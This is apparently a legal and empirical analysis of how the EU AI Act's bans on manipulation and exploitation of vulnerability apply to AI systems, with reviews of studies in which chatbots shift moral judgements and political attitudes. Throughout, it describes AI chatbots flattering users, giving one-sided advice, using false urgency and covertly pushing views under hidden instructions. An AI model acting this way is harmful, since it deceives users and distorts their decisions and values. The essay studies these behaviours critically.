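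Suppose a charity's chatbot introduces itself as a fundraiser, tells a user the true story of a girl who lost a leg to a landmine, and shows her photograph. The influence is open, the pity fits the girl's situation, and the story, like the daughter's tears in Sunstein's example, conveys something relevant to the decision. The Commission accepts appeals to emotion. The appeal is doubtful only under Klenk's test, which counts it as manipulative if the charity tried a hundred stories and kept this one purely because it raised the most money, even though it shows donors a real reason to give. The appeal might also count as manipulative under the other tests if the chatbot learned that the user had recently lost a daughter and chose the story to exploit his grief.

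One-sided evidence is a harder case because every sentence is true. A woman asks a broker's chatbot whether to move her pension into a particular fund. It replies with forty accurate points in favour, more than she could hope to check, and leaves out the high fees. Sunstein would call this manipulation, since he counts making a choice too complicated for others to understand as manipulative. On Noggle's test, it matters that the broker knows she will come away with a misleading picture. Klenk would ask whether the broker cared if the points helped her see her reasons, and the broker probably didn't, given how many there were. The hidden-influence test depends on whether she could easily have noticed what was missing.

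Under the AI Act, the omission could make the chatbot's answer misleading and therefore deceptive. The Commission says that an informed decision requires knowing the available options and their risks and benefits, and she doesn't know them. If she loses much of her pension, the harm could well be significant. It would be less clear that the answer was deceptive if the chatbot had said it would argue only for the fund. People expect an advocate to be one-sided, although that expectation doesn't help them much if they cannot follow the argument.

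The accounts split differently over flattery. Suppose a chatbot tells a man that his plan to leave his job and open a café is brilliant, because it learned in training that users rate praise highly. If software can have aims, this clearly meets Klenk's test, because the praise doesn't depend on whether the plan is good. Sunstein would object that it discourages the man from thinking the plan through. The hidden-influence account is harder to apply if the man enjoys the praise even though he knows the chatbot praises everyone. It is not obvious whom to examine under Noggle's test, since nobody at the company has considered whether this man's confidence is justified.

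The ban can apply even without a human manipulator. The Commission mentions that systems can learn to manipulate when developers train them on human feedback. But it would not treat the behaviour as purposefully manipulative if the behaviour were incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions against likely serious harm. It also accepts AI companions that use human-like features to engage users, if they do not otherwise manipulate users harmfully. Flattery that makes a lonely evening more pleasant is therefore likely to be lawful, but it might not be if it leads someone to lose their livelihood.

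Finally, a security company's AI system might infer from a man's messages that he is anxious and send him an advertisement about burglaries, while his more status-conscious neighbour gets one about how smart the alarm looks. If the men don't know about the profiling, this is manipulation on the hidden-influence account. Klenk would also call it manipulation if the company used the profiles simply to find whatever sold best, even if it explained the profiling to them. Noggle's test is more favourable to the company. If there have been many break-ins nearby and the anxious man had underestimated the danger, the advertisement may only have made his fear fit the facts. Sunstein would ask whether the advertisement gave him information to consider or just frightened him into buying.

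The Commission accepts advertising personalised to users' preferences, but lists highly persuasive messages based on personal data as a possible form of manipulation. A personality profile showing that someone is anxious could help a company address their worries or make them worse, so an authority would have to look at what the system did with the profile. Even if the system used that anxiety to sell an overpriced alarm, the harm is unlikely to be serious enough for the ban to apply.

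### Whether a neutral line exists

A sceptic could object that nobody can separate persuasion from manipulation without taking sides on what people ought to think and feel. Noggle's test requires a view of which emotions are fitting. If a climate campaign frightens teenagers, one official may think their fear matches the danger and another may call it hysteria. Sunstein's "respect" and the Commission's "autonomy" leave similar room for disagreement. Sunstein also thinks manipulation comes in degrees, but an authority must decide whether a company has broken the law.

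There is also no neutral way to present a choice. A surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 90% survival rate or a 10% death rate, and the patient is more likely to agree after hearing the first figure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers this part of the objection with a story about Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. Passengers are bound to bump into one another, but that doesn't entitle Jones to push a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, some non-rational influence is unavoidable, but that doesn't justify using it deliberately.

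More broadly, law often works with contested standards. Courts decide whether a driver took reasonable care or a business acted in good faith without first agreeing on a complete theory of either. The Commission notes that courts must use their own judgement to apply EU consumer law's "average consumer" test, because it is not a statistical test. Barnhill's checklist, which Sunstein reproduces, may be more useful than a definition for the case-by-case assessments that Article 5 requires. Its questions include whether the influence is hidden, plays on weaknesses, undermines self-control or provokes emotions that don't suit the situation. Nearly all the answers suggest manipulation in the case of the voice-cloning scam, but few do for the charity's appeal.

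This reply is convincing for scams and hidden sales tricks, which people with very different values can agree to condemn. It is weaker when the influence changes someone's values. Suppose a chatbot has led a father to care more about his career than his children. To decide whether his new desires are fitting, an authority would have to judge how much a father should care about his career, and he may by now sincerely defend his new priorities. Its decision would be easier to justify if it asked how the chatbot changed his mind: whether it hid what it was doing, gave him reasons he could examine, or exploited a weakness. Those questions also involve judgement, but they don't require the authority to decide what he should value.

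## Distorted decisions and significant harm

An AI system can manipulate or deceive people without breaching Article 5(1)(a), because the ban also requires material distortion and significant harm. The legislators borrowed the wording on distortion from consumer law, where courts have interpreted it for years. The harm threshold has no comparable case law, and critics have objected to it since the first draft.

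### Material distortion

The AI Act's ban applies only if a technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, a condition taken almost word for word from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. The directive protects consumers' economic behaviour and "transactional decisions", such as buying a phone or cancelling a subscription. The AI Act leaves out "economic" and "transactional", so it can also protect someone whom a chatbot persuades to leave a job or stop taking their medication.

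The European Commission interprets an appreciable impairment as a substantial reduction in a person's ability to decide, which can include effects on how they form opinions and beliefs. To make an informed decision, people also need to understand how the AI system may affect their behaviour. This standard is demanding, because few users know how months of using a chatbot may affect them. But the ban applies only if the technique itself impairs the decision, so a user's ignorance isn't enough.

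Consumer authorities only have to show that a practice is likely to change an average consumer's transactional decision, not that it has changed anyone's, as the Commission notes, citing a 2016 judgment about a Danish television company. The Commission applies the same approach to the AI Act. An authority may use scientific knowledge and data about an AI system's real-life effects to show that the system is capable of distorting behaviour, even if it has not yet done so.

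A company could challenge this reading. The directive covers practices that are "likely to" distort behaviour, whereas Article 5(1)(a) requires distortion to be the objective or the effect, and uses "reasonably likely" only for the harm. An authority could answer that the Act also forbids placing such systems on the market, and that this ban would achieve little if officials had to wait until a system had distorted someone's decision.

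### The average consumer

EU consumer law judges a practice by its likely effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Business Companion's *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), a British guide for traders, explains that if a trader targets a particular group, such as a club, the test uses the average member of that group. The test also considers the effect on vulnerable consumers. The Commission similarly asks authorities applying the AI Act to consider the average individual in the group a system targets.

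A test based on the average user works for a poster that everyone sees, but it works badly if every user gets a different message, because a system can look for the one appeal that a particular person finds hard to resist. *The exploitation of vulnerability through personalised marketing communication* (Strycharz and Duivenvoorde, 2021) describes several ways personalised marketing may exploit consumers' vulnerabilities. For instance, a travel company's chatbot might learn that a widower books whenever it mentions places his wife wanted to see. Most people would be unmoved by such messages, so the test would miss the problem. Testing a narrower group doesn't help much either, because the widower may be the only person who received those messages.

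The Commission therefore allows authorities to examine the effect on specific individuals if the effect on an average person is difficult or ineffective to assess, and it gives personalised manipulation as an example. This fits the wording of Article 5(1)(a), which protects "a person" as well as a group. The drawback is that providers cannot know in advance how every user will react.

Consumer law has become more realistic about how people decide. In *Compass Banca*, a case about an Italian bank that offered loans together with unrelated insurance, the Court of Justice accepted in November 2024 that constraints such as cognitive biases may impair an average consumer's decisions. But it did not treat every use of a bias as unlawful. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin's note on the ruling, *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024), the bank's framing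 of the offer was not an aggressive practice, because it involved no harassment, coercion or undue influence. It could still be a misleading practice, depending on the circumstances.

Some organisations want to go further. The European consumer organisation BEUC's *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) recommends a new definition of the average consumer that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. Conventus Law reports that the Dutch consumer authority, ACM, has proposed a definition that describes consumers as having "limited time and cognitive bandwidth" and relying on mental shortcuts. By contrast, the think tank CERRE's *Towards an EU Consumer Law Fit for the Digital Age* (2026) says no fundamental revision is needed and suggests writing the recent case law into the recitals of the next consumer statute. A more realistic definition would help against tricks that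 work on most people, such as false urgency, but it would not help the widower, whose weakness is particular to him.

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation proposed on 11 November 2026, would repeal the directive, partly because it predates personalisation and the "attention economy". The proposal would re-enact the directive's substance, as EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, so the case law would probably remain useful for interpreting the AI Act. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on the proposal.

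### A decision the person "would not have otherwise taken"

To apply these words, a court must compare what someone did with what they would have done in different circumstances. In different passages, the Commission makes the comparison with people who never interacted with the AI system or saw its deceptive content, people who were not subjected to the manipulative technique, and people who were fully aware of the influences on them.

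The answers can differ. A woman asks an insurer's chatbot about cover for her dog, and buys the most expensive policy after it falsely tells her prices will double at midnight. If she had not used the chatbot, she would have bought no insurance. If it had given the same advice without the false deadline, she would have waited a day and chosen a cheaper policy. If she had known the deadline was a trick, she might have gone to a competitor.

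Comparing the conversation with an honest version of it fits the article best, because the ban is about what the technique causes. If the comparison were with no conversation, the court would also attribute the effects of the chatbot's accurate advice to the lie. Comparing the user's decision with one made in full awareness of the influence is too demanding, since many people would buy less if they could see exactly how each advertisement affected them. No court can rerun the conversation, but a company's own tests of different versions may show how users respond to each.

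If the woman would have bought the same policy anyway, the lie did not distort her decision. An authority could still argue that the insurer's objective was to distort it, or that the same lie was likely to distort other customers' decisions.

### Significant harm

The Commission lists the main types of harm as physical, psychological, financial and economic. Physical harm includes damage to property as well as injury, and financial and economic harm includes exclusion and instability as well as lost money. Psychological harm is harder to measure, and the Commission warns that it may build up over time without being immediately apparent. Its example is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent and potentially leads to suicidal behaviour. Several types often occur together, as when an addictive app makes someone anxious and the anxiety stops them sleeping. The word "main" allows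 for other types but doesn't settle whether changed values could be one of them.

The Commission considers several factors when deciding whether harm is significant: its severity, its context and cumulative effects, its scale and intensity, the vulnerability of the people affected, and its duration and reversibility. Losing €600, for example, may annoy a surgeon but leave a pensioner unable to heat her home. A bruise or temporary discomfort is normally too minor to count. Short-term effects can become significant if they happen often, and long-lasting or irreversible harm is typically significant.

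The Commission derived these factors by analogy from other EU laws. The two judgments it cites are about nature conservation, one on cockle fishing in the Dutch Wadden Sea and the other on a road scheme in Ireland. The Commission could not take the factors from consumer law because consumer law has no threshold of significant harm. The analogy is reasonable for lasting damage, but it helps little in deciding how unhappy a chatbot must make someone before the ban applies.

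It is also unclear how far small losses to many people can add up to significant harm. If an AI shopping assistant cheats ten million people out of €2 each, the total loss is €20 million. The article covers harm to a group, and the Commission considers the number of people affected. But the Commission also says the individual effects should always be "material and significant", which suggests that this scheme is outside the ban.

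### The causal link

An authority must connect the technique to the distorted behaviour, and that behaviour to the harm. The Commission asks for a plausible or reasonably likely link, which authorities should judge objectively. The harm need not have happened yet or be expected soon, as long as it is reasonably likely. This makes it easier to apply the ban to techniques that cause addiction-like behaviour, which may take years to damage someone's health.

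The Commission also considers whether the provider or deployer could reasonably have foreseen the harm and took suitable steps to prevent it. It recommends transparency, user controls, and compliance with other laws and industry standards. Causation therefore depends partly on how careful the company was. If two companies sell equally harmful chatbots, the one that tested its product and added safeguards has the better defence. The article contains no such defence, so a court might give less weight to a company's precautions than the Commission does.

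Harm from outside causes doesn't count if the provider could neither foresee nor control them. The Commission gives the example of a user who becomes depressed because of events in their personal life that the provider knows nothing about. A harder case is a man who becomes depressed during a divorce while talking to a companion app every night, because the app may be only one of the causes. The Commission doesn't say how much a system must contribute to the harm for it to count. It says a system's opacity may affect the conclusion about causation, but doesn't say in which direction.

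### The ban on exploiting vulnerability

Article 5(1)(b) focuses on the person affected rather than on the technique. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission explains that vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation already reduce that ability.

Age covers children and older people. One of the Commission's examples is an AI toy that rewards children with virtual praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. Disability includes long-term physical, mental, intellectual and sensory impairments. An app that is merely inaccessible to blind people does not exploit their disability.

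A social or economic situation can be lasting, such as extreme poverty or membership of an ethnic minority, or temporary, such as unemployment or heavy debt. A lender would exploit such a situation by using AI to advertise predatory loans to desperate people in poor postcodes. The Commission excludes loneliness and grievances because anyone may experience them. This is a major gap for companion chatbots, although Article 5(1)(a) may still cover a system that manipulates lonely people.

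Parliament's 2023 draft, as quoted by Franklin and colleagues, also banned exploitation of people's "known or predicted personality traits", which would have included a system that singles out impulsive people. The final Act leaves this out. Consumer law may come to cover more kinds of vulnerability than Article 5(1)(b) does. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed Digital Fairness Act would extend its vulnerability test to "any specific misfortune or circumstance" grave enough to impair a consumer's judgement. A recent bereavement could qualify, but it is not a social or economic situation in the AI Act's sense.

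If both bans seem to apply, the Commission tells authorities to look at the dominant aspect of the exploitation. Article 5(1)(a) takes precedence if the technique works regardless of people's specific vulnerabilities, as with rapidly flashed images. Article 5(1)(b) applies if the system targets one of the listed groups or aims to exploit that group's vulnerabilities, for example by selling unnecessary insurance to older people with reduced cognitive capacity. If a general chatbot manipulates all its users, including some teenagers, the authority should use Article 5(1)(a) but consider the teenagers' age when assessing the harm.

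The choice between the two bans affects what an authority must prove, since Article 5(1)(b) does not require a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique. The German Bundesnetzagentur overlooks this on its website, where it gives identical conditions for both bans, including the use of such techniques. That reading would make Article 5(1)(b) almost redundant, and the article's text does not support it.

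### A fitness chatbot and a music service

The Commission describes a well-being chatbot that is supposed to help users live healthily but exploits their individual vulnerabilities and encourages dangerous habits, such as excessive sport without rest or water. It considers this chatbot prohibited under Article 5(1)(a), even if the provider never intended the harm.

The provider has placed the system on the market, so the first condition is met. The technique is manipulative because the chatbot exploits weaknesses instead of giving reasons. It might tell a woman who is ashamed of her weight that only quitters take rest days. Her behaviour is distorted if she trains through exhaustion when she would otherwise have stopped. The Commission requires only that "certain users" can reasonably be expected to follow such advice, so the condition can be met even if most people would ignore it. A heart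 attack is significant harm, and there is a causal link because the pressure leads her to overtrain and the overtraining causes the heart attack. The Commission assumes that the provider failed to take suitable precautions.

The result could differ if the chatbot gave the same bad advice because of an isolated error, without exploiting anyone's weakness. The advice might then be dangerous but not manipulative, and product safety and liability law would fit the case better.

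In the Commission's example, a music service uses emotion recognition to infer listeners' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too many depressing ones. The service uses an AI system, so it meets the first condition. Whether it uses a listed technique depends largely on whether listeners know that it infers their moods.

Distortion is also doubtful. A listener may play a song she would not otherwise have chosen, but that hardly shows a substantial loss of her ability to decide. The Commission doesn't settle either point, because the service fails the harm condition. People are just listening to music, and nothing suggests that it makes them depressed or anxious. Without likely harm, the required causal link is also missing.

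The Commission's reasoning depends on the limit on depressing songs. If the platform learned that sad listeners stay longer and played them gloomier songs night after night, it could no longer rely on that reasoning. An authority would then have to examine the technique and the distortion properly, and find evidence that the playlists were likely to damage listeners' mental health.

### Whether the harm threshold is too high

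In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that harm can accumulate without any single event crossing a threshold of seriousness. They pointed out that the law on intimate partner violence increasingly addresses the underlying dynamics of a relationship rather than one-off events. They were writing about the first draft, which covered harm only to individuals. The final Act also covers harm to groups, and its preamble mentions harm that accumulates over time, which resolves part of their criticism.

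*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), a paper on chatbots, argues that an AI system that manipulates someone into significant harm over time should be banned outright, but expects such harm to be difficult to prove. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) argues that answers that contain nothing false but leave people with a misleading picture are highly likely to escape the ban. The paper describes the ban too narrowly, as limited to intentional, subliminal manipulation, when the Commission also includes unintended effects and visible techniques. But its point about harm still holds, because a misleading answer may do very little harm to any one reader.

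Political profiling is a clearer example. The EU's data protection law has special rules for automated decisions that significantly affect people. Comparing that law with the AI Act, the Future of Privacy Forum says that profiling voters for political messages could have such an effect without causing significant harm. A voter manipulated by a system may lose no money and feel fine.

Defenders of the threshold can reply that without it the ban would cover much ordinary commerce, especially since the Commission defines the techniques so broadly. One of the Commission's examples of a lawful system is an AI that sends employees fake phishing messages as a security exercise. The exercise deliberately deceives people and distorts their behaviour, but it is legal because it does no significant harm. The ban makes no allowance for a system's benefits, so the company could not defend the exercise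 by showing that it made staff more careful.

Consumer law makes this reply less convincing. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices without a threshold of significant harm, and ordinary advertising has remained legal under it for two decades. The better argument for the threshold is that the AI Act's ban is harsher. It keeps a system off the market, carries the Act's highest fines and applies far beyond sales to consumers, so it is reasonable to reserve it for serious cases.

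The Commission adds that other laws still apply to less harmful manipulation, including the EU rules on manipulative interfaces. These laws work well against a dishonest online shop but less well outside commerce, because the directive protects only consumers dealing with traders. EU rules on political advertising mainly concern transparency and targeting. A campaign group's free chatbot that misleads people about a candidate may breach neither the directive nor Article 5(1)(a) if it sells them nothing and causes none of them significant harm.

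## Evidence that AI systems change people's values

The bans are relevant to value change only if AI systems can cause it, and few experiments test this directly. Most experiments measure attitudes, because a few survey questions can capture them. An attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of something particular, such as a policy. Values are harder to observe because they show in how a person judges many different things over a long time.

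### A chatbot that shifted moral ratings

The most direct evidence comes from Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They recruited 53 people (average age 23) through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of questionable behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly, or a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler. For each one, participants rated how immoral the act was from 1 to 9, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts once more.

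In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act under secret instructions to change the participant's rating. If the rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, for example by asking about the person's motives or the pressure they were under. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness by raising points such as foreseeable harm. If the rating was exactly 5, it chose a direction at random. In the four control rounds, participants chatted about a neutral topic, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs.

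These are the average ratings of the 26 people who returned and had been pushed in both directions:

| Conversation | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards leniency | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Towards strictness | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topic | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

All 47 returning participants had been pushed towards leniency at least once, and across this larger group the ratings fell slightly more, from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The shift towards strictness is more than a full point, a lot for a five-minute chat. Teng and colleagues describe the effects as growing stronger over the two weeks, but the further changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

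The main weakness is that the starting rating determined which way the chatbot pushed. People's ratings vary from day to day, and an unusually high or low rating tends to be followed by one closer to the average, an effect called regression to the mean. The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where many of them would have drifted anyway.

The researchers checked for this by separating the control ratings that started above 5 from those that started below it. Right after the conversations, only the ratings the chatbot had targeted had changed, which is good evidence of an immediate effect. Over the next two weeks, the control ratings that had started high also fell while the targeted ones held steady, so the gap between them narrowed. The researchers tested the two periods separately and did not compare the total change from start to finish, so a lasting effect is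 less certain.

The neutral chats are also an imperfect comparison because participants didn't spend those five minutes thinking about the act. Discussing it even with someone who had no agenda might have softened an extreme rating. A stronger experiment would randomize the direction and include a balanced discussion of the same act.

Participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Teng and colleagues infer from this that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, but that doesn't follow, because a customer can like a salesman and find him convincing while knowing what he is trying to do. The researchers did not report asking participants whether the chatbot had tried to change their minds.

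The abstract and main text also report different effect sizes, which compare a change with how much ratings vary. The largest effect at follow-up is 2.069 in the abstract and 2.269 in the main text. Both figures are very large, and the discrepancy doesn't affect the average ratings, but it is another reason to want a larger study.

Even if the effect is real and lasting, a changed rating does not necessarily mean that a person's values changed. Someone may judge the manager less harshly because they concluded that he was under pressure from his family, and still care about fairness at work as much as before. Participants also rated how much punishment each person deserved, and the chatbot's overall effect on those ratings had disappeared after two weeks. The follow-up used the same eight acts, so it did not test whether participants also judged new cases differently, which would have been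 better evidence that their principles had changed.

Two other experiments from 2026 tried to change people's general outlook, with different results. One of them, *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, studied people's readiness to accept that they may be wrong, which is closer to a lasting principle than a view about one manager. It reports a moderate increase among 400 participants after a dialogue with an AI system, and no detectable decline after 14 days.

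By contrast, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an effect that faded quickly. Its largest follow-up involved 1,104 supporters of the US Democratic Party, some of whom spent five minutes discussing with a chatbot how Republicans think about environmental policy. Those who did felt warmer towards Republicans immediately afterwards, but most of the effect had gone within a week. One likely reason is that people's media use keeps renewing their dislike of the other party.

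### Moral advice in everyday conversations

These experiments show what a chatbot can do when researchers design it to change people's minds. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined ordinary use, analysing 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The team included researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and used AI models to classify the conversations without exposing users' private data.

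One of their categories, "value judgment distortion potential", covers cases where users hand over moral judgements, or their understanding of their own values, to the chatbot. For example, a woman might ask whether her boyfriend's message was manipulative, whether she was wrong to be angry and whether she should leave him, and accept each answer without thinking it through. The researchers rated a case as moderate if the user treated the chatbot as the judge of right and wrong, and as severe if the user systematically relied on it for moral judgement.

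The word "potential" matters because the chatbot's verdicts may match what the woman would have concluded herself, in which case her judgement isn't distorted. Sharma and colleagues compare this with a doctor's control over information and treatment, which could harm a patient's autonomy but often doesn't.

Severe cases were rare, at between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. If people have 100 million chatbot conversations a day, as the researchers assumed, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases a day. When the researchers combined this category with the potential for distorted beliefs and actions, and included moderate cases, the rate was about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but below 1% in those about software development. These estimates are rough because the AI classifier could mistake moderate cases for severe ones. It was within one level of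 human raters' scores in over 95% of test cases, on a four-level severity scale.

The researchers found no conversation in the main sample in which a user's value judgements had become distorted. This is weak evidence that such distortion doesn't happen, because they could detect it only if the user expressed something like regret in the same conversation. A father who had come to put his career before his children, and was happy with his new priorities, would have left no such sign. The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not have seen a change that developed over months.

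In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received more approval than average. Findings from the main sample may help explain this. Users there almost always asked for the moral verdicts and rarely disagreed with them, and a confident answer can be welcome to someone in the middle of an argument. Sharma and colleagues also suggest that people may want to defer to someone else. The ratings record how users felt at the time, so they don't show whether users were glad of the advice a year later. Approval was below average in conversations with signs that value judgements or actions had actually been distorted, partly because those signs often included regret.

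The share of rated conversations with potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why. Chatbots may have changed, users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different kinds of users may have begun rating conversations.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

An AI system can also influence people while it helps them express their own views. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment in which 1,506 participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that favoured one side, and it affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

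*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 participants that extended this work. Sterling Williams-Ceci ran them with colleagues, including several members of the earlier team. In the first, people wrote about standardised tests in schools, and some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, the views of those who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the position in the suggestions than the views of people who wrote without help. The views of the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions also shifted.

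The second experiment covered the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier, so they could measure how each person's view changed. Again, people moved towards the assistant's position, while the control group did not. About three-quarters of those who received AI help called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

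Opinions on the death penalty are closely tied to values, but they also depend on facts. In an example from Science News, a participant typed "In my view", and the AI assistant added that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone could accept this legal argument without feeling differently about punishment.

However, new information can't fully explain the effect. In the first experiment, another group read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing, and this had a weaker effect than the suggestions. People may adjust their opinions to fit what they have written, or work out what they think from their own text. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a related change, in which people writing with an opinionated assistant evaluate and develop the ideas on the screen instead of searching their memories for ideas.

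AI systems may have less effect on settled values. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how people's choices change their preferences, and reports that this happens most often when the original preferences are weak or uncertain. A person who has never thought much about fracking is probably easier to influence in this way than someone with a firm religious objection to the death penalty.

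In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither disclosure reduced the shift in opinions. This is a problem for any rule that relies on disclosure to protect users.

Knowing about bias may protect people better against open argument than against autocomplete suggestions. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of economic misconceptions when they perceived it as politically biased. Their participants could distrust an opponent's arguments, whereas autocomplete suggestions appear in the middle of a person's own sentence. Williams-Ceci's experiments measured only short-term effects, so it is unclear whether the changes would last or build up with daily use.

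### Political persuasion and how long it lasts

The largest experiments concern political attitudes. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. A typical conversation lasted nine minutes. One of the most persuasive models, a version of GPT-4o, raised agreement with its position by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group.

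The experiments also compared methods of persuasion, and instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked best. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point, and "moral reframing", which connects a policy to moral concerns, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. This suggests that the models mainly changed what people believed about an issue rather than what they cared about.

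The training methods and instructions that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. When more of their partner's claims were false, people were barely more likely to feel that it had made things up.

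That study found that AI was more persuasive than every group it was compared with, including champion debaters and professional fundraisers. Its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to human writing speeds and message lengths. This also suggests that AI succeeded because of the amount of information it provided, rather than some special power over people's values.

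The effects fade, but not always completely. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained after one month. In the 2026 study, 2,782 people answered the same questions again five to ten months after their conversations. By then, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Talking to an AI also changed people's behaviour in one experiment, but the change didn't seem to last. Participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children, and those who had talked to an AI fundraiser gave about 21 pence more than a control group. Four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and could no longer detect an effect. If the AI had made people value charity more, some increase in giving might have remained, although a small one would have been hard to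 detect.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

A single conversation is a poor test of gradual influence. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports a field experiment, which ended in autumn 2026, in which researchers gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed it to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot.

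After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion had shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, which is barely distinguishable from zero. Some users of the unmodified chatbot had one openly persuasive conversation at the end of the experiment, which shifted their attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. In a hypothetical vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the vote by one percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

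Part of the explanation is that the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the targeted participants never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage such conversations. Rarity isn't the whole explanation, because people whose earlier conversations offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as those with the fewest, and were no more persuaded. The messages were also short, with a median of 54 words on basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

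The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas the effects of many of the hidden messages had days or weeks to fade. Among people who had an opening for a hidden message within a day of the final survey, the effect of hidden persuasion was larger, at 0.099, but still less than a third of the open conversation's effect.

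Some participants seem to have noticed the chatbot's influence, since those with the modified version were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it. These differences were about 0.13 points on a five-point scale, and these participants trusted and used the chatbot about as much as the others did. All participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, which may have made them more alert than ordinary users.

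This is the best evidence against the fear that a company could easily change millions of minds with one hidden instruction, but it may not apply to every kind of gradual influence. Most people seldom discuss basic income, but they often ask for advice about work, family and money, and each time an AI system could favour ambition over loyalty or spending over thrift.

In a smaller test in the same study, Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. They instructed it to present social media favourably to some participants and even-handedly to others. The favourable version shifted attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. A slanted chatbot therefore had more influence when people were already talking about the subject. However, the researchers chose basic income partly because they expected opinions on it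 to be easy to change, and people's values are probably more stable.

### What each study measured

The table compares the main studies. An openly persuasive conversation is one in which the AI argued directly for a position.

| Study | What it measured | Whether participants noticed | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teng and colleagues | Moral judgements of eight acts | Unclear; they rated both chatbots similarly | Apparently two weeks |
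| Sharma and colleagues | Potential for distorted beliefs, moral judgements and actions | Unclear; they rarely objected to moral verdicts | Not measured |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Attitudes to social issues | Mostly not | Measured only in the short term |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political attitudes | Openly persuasive | 36–42% left after one month |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Political attitudes and donations | Openly persuasive, but not identified as AI | Attitudes: about 14% left after five to ten months; donations: no detectable effect after four and a half months |
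| Velez and colleagues, hidden persuasion | Attitudes to basic income | Slightly more suspicion than in the control group | Very small effect after eight weeks of use; no later follow-up |

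## Whether a change of values falls under the AI Act ban

These experiments suggest that a chatbot can shift some moral judgements, at least for a while. On the most natural reading of Article 5(1)(a), a company that offers such a chatbot breaks the ban only if the change in values leads to a decision that causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A company could then change what thousands of people care about without breaking the ban, as long as nobody was likely to suffer significant harm as a result.

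### What the Commission says about values

The best support for a wider reading of the ban is a passage on subliminal techniques in the European Commission's Guidelines. Such a technique must be capable of influencing behaviour without the person noticing the influence, understanding how it works or realising that it affects their "decision-making or value- and opinion-formation". The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban covers techniques that influence how people form values and opinions, not only those that influence decisions. It gives the example of an unlabelled deepfake about a matter of public interest.

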